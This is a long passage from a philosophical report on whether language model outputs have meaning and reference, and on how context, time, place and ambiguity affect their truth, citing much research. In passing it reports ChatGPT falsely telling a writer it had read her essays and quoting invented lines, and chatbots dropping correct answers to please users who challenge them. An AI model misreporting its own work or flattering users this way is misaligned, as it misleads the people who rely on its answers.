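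If the outputs mean nothing, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply the meaning. If an ant's trail in the sand spelled out an English sentence, a passer-by could read it while knowing that the ant had said nothing. They call this "ersatz meaning", which a reader creates by pretending that a competent speaker produced the string. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat can. In their view, there is no fact about which sense "bat" has in the reply. The reader settles on the animal because only that interpretation makes the reply relevant, and because it is more likely to teach her something.

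### The octopus on the telegraph cable

An older objection concerns language models' lack of contact with the world. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller presented it as a thought experiment. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through a cable on the seabed. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

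Bender and Koller defined form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they defined meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. They concluded that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that a language model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", which is different from learning that Paris is the capital.

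A present-day assistant would produce plenty of text about bears and sticks, because people have written about both. That weakens the octopus story as a test of usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant's word "bear" refers to bears.

### How words keep their reference

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam are the best-known defenders of this view, and Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply it to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is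 true only of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because, unlike an ant trail of the same shape, it belongs to a chain of uses that leads back to Peano.

Putnam's examples extend this to general words. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, because she uses the word for whatever tree experts use it for. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet that seems exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. The word "water" refers to a different liquid there, even when nobody on either planet knows any chemistry and people on both have the same beliefs about what they drink.

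If this is right, language models receive more than form. They receive strings that people have used to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough to give the outputs reference, whether or not the program has any access to that history. Their thought experiment supports the opposite conclusion from the octopus example. Izzy has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and he communicates with the outside only through a screen that displays text and sends his replies. He gradually becomes a fluent correspondent. Most people would presumably accept that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano.

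One can accept both thought experiments, because Bender and Koller asked what a system can learn from text, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only what its words refer to. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano but still refers to him. Similarly, the octopus could be unable to help someone facing a bear even though its word "bear" refers to bears. But this requires the octopus, or the language model, to count as part of the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen think appearances favour counting language models as members, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

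Cappelen and Dever (2021) take externalism further in *Making AI Intelligible*. They object that existing versions rely on features of human life, such as perception and evolutionary history, and they want a version that doesn't. Their main example is an invented neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. They think nobody can find out what makes the number an assessment of Lucie by inspecting the network's 150,000 or so connections, just as nobody can discover why a banknote is valuable by examining its molecules. They suggest that the output is about Lucie because she is the "dominant causal source" of the information fed into the system, even if some of that information is wrong. By the same reasoning, "Sydney" in the assistant's reply refers to Sydney because the city is the main source of what people have written using that name.

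Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that facts outside the head help to fix reference, but they insist on Kripke's condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor. So acquiring a word from a community is not enough, and a general intention to speak as the community does would still not settle whether a sentence containing "bat" is about the animal or the sports equipment. They add that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a language model has one code for the name. If a famous boxer were the dominant source for that code, a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer.

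The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the chain, but not that a speaker with no new use for the name needs an extra intention to stay on it. The objection about Muhammad again assumes that the initial code is all the program has to work with, when the later computation also depends on whose credit file is in the prompt.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit deference is not very demanding. In their version of the Peano story, the student defers to a web page because she acquired a concept of Peano by reading it, and she can combine that concept with others to form thoughts that explain her later uses of the name. Whether a language model has anything that works like her concept is largely a question for experiments. The direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations is a candidate, since the model acquired it in training and it affects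 what the model writes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that such a direction encodes only statistics about tokens, but this doesn't follow from the model having learned by predicting tokens, any more than it follows from Izzy having learned from a screen that he has concepts only of pixels.

### What the sentence means and what the system means

Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful text, text is meaningful only if its producer had communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first. In a more recent book, Cappelen and Dever reject the third and describe ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, arguing that it is false even of people.

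In their example, Dr. X wants Mary, the patient in Room 9, to have her medication at six. The doctor looks at a watch that shows four, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, so the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The doctor had something else in mind, but the words still had a meaning the nurse could act on. This intuition conflicts with the one about Sita and the bat, and it is at least as strong.

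The same distinction applies to the reply about Sydney, once we also separate off the reader:

- In English, the sentence means that Sydney is the capital of Australia. That is false, because the capital is Canberra.
- What the system means by it is disputed. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it means nothing. On the later view of Cappelen and Dever, it means what the sentence means. Stone and Stojnić leave this question aside.
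- What a reader may take from it depends on the reader. One comes away believing that Sydney is the capital, while another, who has lived in Canberra, concludes that the assistant is unreliable.

The meaning of the sentence in English is enough to make the reply false. If a printer's error replaced "Canberra" with "Sydney" in an atlas's entry for Australia's capital, the entry would be false, even though nobody meant to say that Sydney is the capital and perhaps nobody believes it. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe the sentences stating invented facts in chatbots' outputs as "false, on their most natural interpretation", and premise 1 requires no more than this.

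Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that, without an intention behind the reply, nothing makes English the right language in which to interpret it. For yes/no questions, the user's own intentions answer this objection. A user who asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia has chosen English, and she means the city by "Sydney" and the seat of government by "capital". The assistant's "yes" selects one of the two answers to her question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave room for something similar when they discuss the word "tall", since they set aside outputs that take its sense from a user's prompt.

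We can call the reply meaningful without giving the program credit for it. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had sent. It replied that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. Her complaint depends on what ChatGPT's sentences mean in English, not on any theory of what it had in mind.

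For the same reason, the falsehood about Sydney is not by itself evidence for or against a world model. A program with no model of Australia might produce the sentence because "Sydney" occurs near "Australia" more often than any other city's name does. Another program might have a single coherent model in which Sydney is the capital, and would then also say that the federal parliament meets there. A third might have the right capital in its model but go along with what the user seems to believe. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which chatbots frequently gave up correct answers when users challenged them. A researcher could tell the three programs apart only by asking further questions or examining their activations.

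### Meaning as inference

Some arguments that a language model's outputs are meaningful don't depend on its words referring to things in the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Piantadosi and Hill's view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a program could learn from text. It also reports a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

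The word "and" is the easiest case. To mean "and" by it, one must be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can have this same structure, with "on" and "off" in place of "true" and "false". The structure concerns truth only if A and B are already sentences with content.

This objection has less force against Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which bases meaning on a community's norms, because nobody holds a circuit to those norms. Brandom does not start from truth conditions. On his account, someone who asserts that Sydney is the capital of Australia becomes committed to what follows from it, such as the capital being on the coast, and loses the right to say that the capital is Canberra. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) propose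 inferentialism as the right theory of meaning for language models, partly because it lets them stay neutral about whether the models have intentions.

Their reason for rejecting truth-conditional semantics is less convincing. They say that truth in language models is relative to the training data, so a theory that equates meaning with truth conditions would make the outputs meaningless. But training data affect which sentences a program produces, not the conditions under which those sentences are true. If every document in the training data named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the program would probably say so too, and it would be wrong.

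Arai and Tsugawa also develop a consensus theory of truth for language models, based on the models' interaction with people and post-training with human ratings. But truth cannot be only agreement among raters, because raters make mistakes. Stone and Stojnić note that non-expert raters often prefer a convincing answer that supports a mistaken user.

Inferentialism is compatible with the single-model hypothesis. It denies that internal representations of the world give words their meaning, but such representations could still explain why a program makes the inferences it does. Arai and Tsugawa go further, arguing that language models generate meaning without representing an external world. If this is a claim about what is inside the programs, it contradicts premise 4, because there would be no body of information about the world to explain how the answers fit together. Othello-GPT, whose activations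 encode the state of the board, is evidence against it as a general claim about programs of this type. Inferentialism also suggests testing whether a program keeps to its commitments across chats. If it says in one chat that Sydney is Australia's capital, it should deny in another that Canberra is.

### Language without propositions

*Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that language models invent facts because they represent the meanings of tokens but not whole propositions, such as the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia. On this view, only propositions can be true or false, so a model that cannot represent them cannot represent truth either, and truth cannot guide what it writes. Better training data would not fix this, and the paper treats unreliable data as a separate problem.

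This argument depends on premise 1, because an invented fact is a false statement, and a meaningless string cannot be false. It is an objection to premise 4, because if nothing inside the program corresponds to a proposition, the program can hardly draw its answers from a store of propositions.

Whether a language model's answers have truth conditions depends largely on what counts as representing a proposition. *Language Without Propositions* defines a proposition as a separate, recombinable unit that has a truth value or a probability, that can change independently of other units, and that training or design has linked to a checkable state of affairs. Current systems do not meet this standard. The paper grants that they represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors, but denies that each fact has its own separate unit.

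The main evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter a single fact in a model. In a study by De Cao and colleagues, a model completed "The capital of Namibia is" with "Namibia". After the researchers corrected this to "Windhoek", the model became less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia, whereas correcting one entry in a database would not have changed the other.

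The lack of a separate unit for each fact rules out a list of stored truths, but not a single world model. An ordinary map has no separate unit for the fact that Canberra is closer to Sydney than to Perth. That fact depends on the positions of the three cities, and moving one of them changes many other facts at once. The damage to the fact about Moscow is harder to explain this way, because correcting a label in Namibia should not affect Russia on a map. It may show that the model's information about capitals was tangled together, or only that the editing method was too crude to change one fact at a time.

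## Questions whose answer depends on time, place or speaker

Whether "I live in Sydney" is true depends on who writes it, even though its words keep their meaning, whereas "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whoever writes it and wherever they are. Many questions people ask language models also have answers that depend on the speaker, time or place. If a model answers such a question with "yes" in one chat and "no" in another, both answers may be true, so the difference is not by itself a reason to think that the model has two pictures of the world.

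### Character, content and circumstance

The philosopher David Kaplan gave the most influential account of such sentences in *Demonstratives* (1989). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, Mary and John each say "I am a philosopher", and only Mary is one. Kaplan separates two kinds of meaning, character and content. An expression's character is the rule English speakers learn for using it, such as the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. Its content is what the rule yields on a particular occasion. The sentence has the same character whoever says it, but when Mary says it, its content is that Mary is a philosopher, and when John says it, its content is that John is. Unlike an ambiguous word such as "bat", "I" has only one character, though it can refer to any number of people.

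On Kaplan's theory, a context of use supplies at least a speaker, a time, a place and a possible world. "I" refers to the speaker, "now" to the time and "here" to the place. Once the context has determined a sentence's content, that content is true or false relative to a circumstance of evaluation, which Kaplan takes to be a time and a possible world. These are usually the time and world of the context, but not always. Suppose Mary says "It is possible that I am not a philosopher". We use the context to determine that "I" refers to Mary, then ask whether there is another possible world in which she is not a philosopher, perhaps because she went into mathematics. Nobody has to be speaking in that world. Kaplan thought that a logic which represents contexts and circumstances in the same way obscures their different roles.

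According to Premise 2 of the argument for a single world model, an answer is true or false only given an interpretation and a circumstance. Kaplan's distinction between character and content makes this more precise. The character of "I live in Sydney" doesn't specify who is speaking, so an interpretation that gave only the character wouldn't determine whether the sentence is true.

### Three questions for a language model

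The right answer to "Is cannabis legal here?" is yes in Toronto and no in Singapore, but the prompt may not include the user's location. Even a program with the user's address would have to determine how large an area "here" covers, because a city and the country around it can have different rules. According to Kaplan, the size of that area depends on what the speaker intends. "Here" refers to the user's location rather than the data centre's, because the assistant's "yes" answers the user's question.

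The question "Who is the president?" doesn't specify a country or a time. Some philosophers think the present tense works like "now", so that what a present-tense sentence says includes a time. On Kaplan's theory, what a sentence says can instead stay the same and be true at one time and false at another. Either way, the answer depends on which time is meant, and a language model's training text ends months or years before anyone uses the model.

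The recorded telephone message "I am not here now" raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals* mentions it in connection with uses of "now" that do not refer to the moment of speaking. If "now" meant the moment of recording, the message would be false, since the speaker was there to record it. Callers take "now" to mean the moment they hear the message. Users likewise take "The president is …" to be about the day they ask, so an out-of-date answer is false even if it would have been true when the training text was written.

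In the question "Are you conscious?", it is unclear what "you" refers to. The word normally refers to the addressee, and who that is plausibly depends partly on what the speaker intends. A user might mean the assistant persona, the program running in this one chat, or the weights used in thousands of chats at once. One company's assistant could answer "yes" and another's "no" without contradiction, because the two answers are about different systems. The meaning of "conscious" is a separate problem.

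Different answers to a question that depends on time, place or speaker can all be true of the same world. For example, Toronto and Singapore each have their own laws, and France has had different presidents at different times.

### Writing the parameter into the question

This suggests a test. If a model's answers differ between contexts, write the missing parameter into the question and ask again in each context.

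| Question | What it leaves open | With the parameter written in |
|---|---|---|
| Is cannabis legal here? | place and time | Was it legal for adults to buy cannabis in Toronto on 1 January 2026? |
| Who is the president? | country and time | Who was president of France on 1 January 2020? |
| Are you conscious? | addressee and time | Was Claude Haiku 4.5 conscious on 1 January 2026? |

If the new answers agree, the context explains the earlier difference. If they still disagree, the language model has given incompatible answers to one question, and at least one of them is false. The single-model hypothesis predicts agreement, but agreement does not prove it, because separate models of the world can also agree, as two independent encyclopaedias can.

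The test works only if the question left the parameter open. Adding "according to Ptolemy" to the question about Mercury would also make the answers agree, but it would change the question from one about Mercury's orbit to one about what Ptolemy wrote. The encyclopedia gives a way to tell these cases apart. A sentence depends on context if one speaker can say it and another can say its negation without the two contradicting each other. "Cannabis is legal here" depends on context, since a speaker in Toronto can say it and a speaker in Singapore can deny it without contradiction. "The planet Mercury orbits the Earth" does not, because a follower of Ptolemy who says it contradicts a modern astronomer who denies it.

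Some philosophers would reject this criterion because of words such as "every". A teacher who tells a colleague "Every student has a pencil" means the students in her class. Kent Bach and Scott Soames hold that the sentence itself covers all the students in the universe, and that she uses it to convey something narrower. The written-in test does not depend on who is right, because both sides would agree on what "every student in this class" means.

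### Taste and contested judgement

Suppose an assistant tells Joe, who loves Vegemite, that it is tasty, and tells Sasha, who hates it, that it isn't. Whether the assistant has contradicted itself depends on what "tasty" means.

Contextualists think context supplies a standard of taste, much as it supplies a place for "here". Glanzberg (2007), in *Context, content, and relativism*, defends a view of this kind and models words for taste on adjectives like "tall". A philosopher who plays professional basketball may be tall for a philosopher but not for a basketball player. If each user's taste sets the standard, the assistant told Joe that Vegemite suits his taste and told Sasha that it doesn't suit hers, and both answers are true. The difficulty is that Joe and Sasha seem to disagree about Vegemite, and they wouldn't if each were talking about a different taste.

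John MacFarlane's relativism accounts for the disagreement by adding a second context, the context of assessment, which is the situation of whoever judges the claim (*Relativism*, 2011). "Vegemite is tasty" is accurate as assessed by someone who likes Vegemite and inaccurate as assessed by someone who doesn't, no matter who said it. If Joe reads Sasha's chat, he is right, in his own context of assessment, to judge that the assistant told her something false, and she is right, in hers, to judge the same about his chat.

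Nonindexical contextualism lies between these two views. On this view, as on MacFarlane's, the assistant affirmed to Joe exactly what it denied to Sasha. The circumstance of evaluation includes a taste, as well as a world and a time, but the original conversation determines which taste. Whether each answer is accurate therefore doesn't depend on who assesses it.

To separate this view from relativism, MacFarlane asks when a speaker must take an assertion back. A ten-year-old says that fish sticks are tasty and grows up to find them disgusting. For the nonindexical contextualist, the old assertion can stand, because the child's taste at the time was the one that mattered. For the relativist, the adult must retract it. If the relevant taste in each chat is the user's, the three views give these verdicts on the assistant:

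| View | Is the same content affirmed to Joe and denied to Sasha? | Can both answers be accurate? | Must the assistant retract one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | no | yes | no |
| Nonindexical contextualism | yes | yes | no |
| Relativism | yes | not as assessed by any single taste | yes, if it judges both by one taste |

The relativist verdict is awkward to apply because it is unclear what taste an assistant has. If the assistant adopts the taste of whichever user it is talking to, it must disown its answer to Joe whenever it talks to Sasha, and vice versa.

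None of the three views requires a second world. MacFarlane keeps the world of the original conversation fixed and varies only the taste. On his view, the world alone does not settle whether Vegemite is tasty, so the semantic claim in this report's title needs a qualification. The psychological claim is unaffected, because a single body of information about how Vegemite tastes and what each user likes could produce both answers. On all three views, a model that answered "Does Joe find Vegemite tasty?" with "yes" to Joe and "no" to Sasha would give one wrong answer.

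Whether a claim with "might" is true can depend on someone's information, much as the truth of a claim about taste can depend on someone's tastes. Suppose two relatives ask an assistant about the same patient. The first mentions only a fever, and the assistant replies that it might be malaria. The second adds that a reliable test has ruled malaria out, and the assistant replies that it can't be. A contextualist can treat each answer as a claim about the information in that chat, so the two are compatible. On MacFarlane's account, the first answer is inaccurate as assessed by the second relative, who knows more. Both answers can still come from a single view of malaria. If they do, the model should give both relatives the same answer to "Is a fever alone compatible with malaria?"

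Moral questions are harder, because people disagree about whether the answers depend on an unstated standard. Suppose an assistant tells a vegetarian that eating meat is wrong and tells a farmer that it isn't. Someone who thinks moral claims depend on a standard can treat this like the Vegemite case, but someone who thinks there is one right answer will conclude that the assistant told one of them a falsehood, and that adding "by utilitarian standards" only replaces the claim with a different one. The written-in test can't settle this dispute, because applying it requires already taking a side.

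### How models fill in a place

Early systems handled such questions with crude defaults. In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in one widely used collection had answers that depended on when or where someone asked. They took questions that named a place, removed the name, and collected the right answers for several locations. They then tested a system that looked up passages in Wikipedia and another, BART-large, that answered from its weights alone.

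When the question named no place, the system that used Wikipedia answered correctly in 24% of cases about the United States, 10% of those about India, 6% of those about other common locations and 3% of those about rare ones. Only 42 cases concerned the United States and 20 India, but the bias toward the United States is clear. Restoring the place, with a phrase such as "in Tokyo", raised this system's overall accuracy from 6% to 25% and BART-large's from 7% to 15%. Some of that gain was inevitable, because a system that receives the same words for every location can't give a different answer for each. Still, once the question named a place, many of the systems' answers depended on it in the right way.

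Disputed territories are a stronger test, because the place is already in the question. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of 726 questions about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. The paper tested several language models and found that their answers about who owns a territory tended to change when the same question was asked in a different language. It calls this geopolitical bias.

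Kaplan's contexts do not include language as a parameter. "Does Crimea belong to Ukraine?" has the same content as an accurate Russian translation, and neither version contains a word like "here", whose reference depends on where it is said. A "yes" in one language and a "no" in the other therefore conflict, unless the question is ambiguous in some other way. It may be, because "belong" could refer to control or to recognition. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, while most governments regard it as part of Ukraine. A fair comparison would ask the same model "Who controls Crimea?" and "Which countries claim Crimea?" in both languages. If those answers agreed across languages, the model would have one set of facts about Crimea but apply "belong" and its Russian translation differently.

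*This Land is {Your, My} Land* draws a stronger conclusion, that multilingual models store and recall facts differently depending on the language. Different answers are good evidence about recall, but they don't show that the facts are stored separately, because a single store could contain both countries' claims and the language of the prompt could determine which one the model gives.

### How models fill in a time

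In 2021, writing the date into a question worked much less well than writing in the place. When Zhang and Choi added phrases such as "as of 2017", overall accuracy fell slightly, by less than a percentage point from about 19% for the system that used Wikipedia and from 16% to 15% for BART-large. The date helped somewhat when it was the day on which a new answer had become correct. But when the answer had never changed, adding a date lowered accuracy from 44% to 29% for the Wikipedia system and from 27% to 20% for BART-large.

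When it isn't given a date, a model tends to answer as of some time before its training text ends. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The training text of Meta's LLaMa2 ran to September 2022, but its answers matched the facts of 2019 best. Zhao and colleagues then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on answers that were correct for 2022. The training and test questions contained no dates. Its score for 2022 rose by up to 62%, and fine-tuning towards 2010 gave it 2.8 times its original score for that year. LLaMa2 already had some chance of getting the training examples right, so the fine-tuning probably changed which year's facts it used more than it taught it new facts.

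*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,746 cases in which one person had succeeded another in a post, such as head of state, chief executive or head coach. Four base models were given each question in two forms, "Who is …?" and "As of [date], who was …?", with a date from the successor's term. On the undated question, each preferred the predecessor in 53 to 54% of cases.

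Hossain and colleagues studied conflicts in which a model had the newer fact but favoured the older one when the question was undated. After they excluded facts that a model could not produce even with a date, conflicts made up from 4% of the remaining cases for the smallest model to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a date at the start of the prompt recovered the newer answer in 61 to 81% of the conflicts. These recovery rates do not measure how often a date helps in general, because they counted a case as a conflict only if the model had already favoured the newer answer when the question was dated.

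Their other experiments tested how the date changes the answer. They copied the activations at one layer, at the last word of the prompt, from a run of the dated question into a run of the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer in 72 to 85% of cases. The same weights could therefore produce either name, and a small part of the computation determined which one the model gave. We would expect this if the model had one history of the post and looked up the holder at the wrong date. The result would also fit two separate bodies of information with a switch between them, so it does not distinguish the single-model hypothesis from the fragment hypothesis.

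### Whether there is one setting for the current year

If one time parameter governed a model's answers, changing it should change everything that depends on the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested this with two measures. They asked the model for the current year. They also gave it openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of "is", "are" and "will". The earliest year for which the past tense is no longer more likely is the present year implied by the model's verb tenses.

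After post-training, the two measures agreed to within about a year. They diverged when van Adrichem and colleagues put "The current year is …" into the instructions before the conversation, using 351 different years from 1900 to 2250. One version of the small open model OLMo2-1B, which they had trained with instructions of this kind, stated the new year correctly 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The year at which it switched from past to present tense always stayed between 2019 and 2030. Larger models had the same problem to varying degrees. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time but changed its tenses correctly for only 53% of the years, which was the best result of any model.

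Changing the weights did not make the model's stated year agree with the year implied by its tenses either. When the researchers moved every year in the post-training data by a fixed amount, the model stated the shifted year almost perfectly, but its tenses matched exactly for only one of eight target years. Edits aimed at the tenses brought them within six years of each target, but the model still gave 2022 or 2023 as the current year. The two measures also depended on different parts of the computation. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's activations that controlled the tense after a year, but no comparable mechanism for the direct question of what year it is, where the parts that mattered varied with the wording.

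These models have no single setting for the current year. This is limited evidence for the fragment hypothesis, because it comes from the models' choice of verb tense rather than their answers to questions. The tenses they chose closely matched how often each tense appeared with each year in the pretraining text. A model that writes "In 2005 there was" after being told that the year is 1988 may be following a habit of written English, and its answers to questions about 1988 may still be consistent with one another.

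Many open chat models come with a template that inserts today's date into hidden instructions before the user's message, sometimes next to the date at which the training text ended. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only today's date and gave six models tasks whose correct results did not depend on it: multiple-choice exam questions, school mathematics, programming problems and instructions to follow. The models always chose the most probable next token, and repeating a run with the same date produced exactly the same text.

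Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of answers from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Moving the date by just one day changed 4.3%. Total scores moved by only about two percentage points because most of the changes cancelled out. The average share of answers that changed ranged from 2.7% for Mistral-Small-24B to 15.9% for SmolLM3-3B.

If a model's answer to a factual or mathematical question changes with the date, that is a real inconsistency, since the content and the correct answer are the same on both days. But the model is unlikely to have a different picture of algebra for each day. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the number of prompts processed together, which adds no information, altered about as many results as moving the date by a day. Both changes probably alter the answer on items where two continuations are almost equally likely.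 The written-in test therefore needs a control. If answers still differ after the parameter is in the question, researchers should check that they differ more often than after an irrelevant change.

### A changed date or a changed persona

Fine-tuning might shift the date a model treats as the present by much more than a few years. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes instructions for judging whether a fine-tuned model has adopted a nineteenth-century persona. The signs include giving a year in the 1800s as the current year, and mentioning telegraphs, horse-drawn carriages or Queen Victoria when asked about current technology or events. Refusing to state the year does not count as giving a nineteenth-century date.

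A model could show most of these signs either because its time parameter has moved to 1860 while everything else stayed the same, or because it is imitating a person who lived then. The written-in test can distinguish these explanations. "Who was president of the United States in 2010?" specifies the year, so a model with only a changed date should still answer "Barack Obama", perhaps in an odd tense, while a model imitating a Victorian should say it doesn't know. Questions whose answers don't depend on the date are just as useful. The cause of cholera was the same in 1860 as it is today, so a model that blames bad air has adopted the period's beliefs as well as its date.

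The instructions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* call for a model that adopts a persona, behaving as a person of the time and not acknowledging that it is a present-day AI assistant. A high score on these instructions would not show that a single time parameter had shifted. Experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues make a single parameter less likely, because even training designed to shift the year usually left the tenses unchanged. *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well language models represent the past, cites work by Benjamin Breen showing that a model pretrained on nineteenth-century writing does not necessarily have a coherent historical point of view.

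## Ambiguous, underspecified and vague questions

Adding a place and a date is enough to settle "Is cannabis legal here?", but some questions lack a single true answer for other reasons and need a different repair. Four kinds are easy to confuse:

- Ambiguity: the words have several meanings. "Has Mercury ever orbited the Earth?" can be about the planet or the spacecraft. Writing "the planet Mercury" removes the problem.
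- Underspecification: the words have one meaning but leave out a detail that the answer depends on. "Can I take ibuprofen with my other tablets?" has no answer until the user names the tablets. Missing times and places belong here too.
- Vagueness: the word has borderline cases. "Do 40 grains of sand make a heap?" stays hard even for a fluent speaker who has counted the grains.
- False presupposition: no direct answer is true. Neither "yes" nor "no" is right for "Was Einstein's second Nobel Prize also for physics?", because he won only one.

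Vagueness differs from ignorance. In a 1902 dictionary entry quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Sanders Peirce attributed the uncertainty to the speaker, whose "habits of language were indeterminate", rather than to the interpreter's ignorance. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that even a detailed rubric that makes a word's meaning clear can leave borderline cases. A language model that has to give a verdict on such a case makes its own judgement, although the verdict appears to follow from the rubric.

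### Four treatments of one ambiguous question

Suppose that "Mercury" has only two admissible interpretations in the question about orbiting the Earth: the planet and the spacecraft. "Mercury has orbited the Earth" is then false if "Mercury" means the planet and true if it means the spacecraft.

The simplest treatment is to choose one interpretation and judge the sentence by it. A cooperative answerer picks the one the user most likely means and names it, as in "No, the planet Mercury orbits the Sun." The words "the planet" let a user who meant the spacecraft notice the misinterpretation.

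Supervaluation evaluates a sentence without choosing one interpretation. The sentence is true if it is true on every admissible interpretation, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Mercury has orbited the Earth" is true only of the spacecraft, so it is neither true nor false. "Mercury has been in space" is true, since it holds for both the planet and the spacecraft. So a cooperative answerer can reply "yes" to "Has Mercury ever been in space?" without finding out which one the user meant, but should ask or give both answers if the question is whether Mercury has orbited the Earth.

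This seems wrong for a user who was thinking of the spacecraft. Her question had an answer, and "neither" describes only the words she typed. Supervaluation suits vagueness better, because someone who says "heap" usually has no exact boundary in mind. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists Kit Fine's 1975 work among the formal frameworks for such indeterminate meanings. On a supervaluationist account, each admissible interpretation of "heap" sets an exact minimum number of grains, and "40 grains make a heap" is neither true nor false if the minimum is below 40 on some interpretations and above 40 on others. An odd consequence is that "There is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap" is true, because every interpretation has a minimum, even though it is not true of any particular number that it is the smallest.

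Subvaluation, the counterpart of supervaluation, counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one admissible interpretation. "Mercury has orbited the Earth" and "Mercury has never orbited the Earth" are then both true. But "Mercury has and has never orbited the Earth" is not, as long as the name keeps one meaning throughout, because neither interpretation makes both halves true. So in this logic, joining two true sentences with "and" doesn't always produce a true sentence. If someone asks whether Mercury has orbited the Earth, a bare "yes" would be true, but so would a bare "no", so neither is informative. The cooperative reply is "Yes, the spacecraft has, but the planet hasn't."

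The verdicts "neither" and "both" resemble the gaps and gluts of the four-valued logic described earlier, but here they come from the meanings of words rather than from missing or conflicting information.

All three treatments leave out the people in the conversation. Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, bring them in by giving each agent an interpretation function, π, which says whether a simple sentence is true in a given state of the world. Let p be "Mercury has orbited the Earth", and let ω be the actual state. If the user means the planet and the assistant means the spacecraft, then:

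- π for the user gives p the value false in ω.
- π for the assistant gives p the value true in ω.

What they believe about each other depends on whether they realise that the sentence has two meanings. Halpern and Kets define a version of the logic for each case:

- With "innermost scope", we evaluate a claim about someone's beliefs by that person's own interpretation. The user and the assistant then agree that the assistant accepts p and the user rejects it, and both can see that they have no quarrel about the facts.
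- With "outermost scope", we evaluate everything from one agent's standpoint, including what the other agent believes. According to the assistant, both of them believe p. According to the user, both of them believe that p is false. Neither has any reason to ask what the other means, and if the assistant says "yes", the user will think that it has got its astronomy wrong.

Halpern and Kets consider the second situation common. To avoid it, a cooperative answerer has to evaluate p using the user's interpretation function instead of its own, and ask the user when it can't tell what that function is.

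Their own example of such a disagreement has two agents, one sentence and a single state of the world, so ambiguity doesn't require a second world. The movements of the planet and the spacecraft are the same whoever is asking, and they determine the answer once someone specifies which of the two is meant. Supervaluation and subvaluation also keep the world fixed while they compare interpretations. As noted earlier, ambiguity violates the part of premise 3 that requires the interpretation to stay the same across prompts. Vagueness may also require us to concede that the world determines the number of grains but not always whether they make a heap. In that case the question about 40 grains is not truth-evaluable, but this doesn't require a second world either.

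### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

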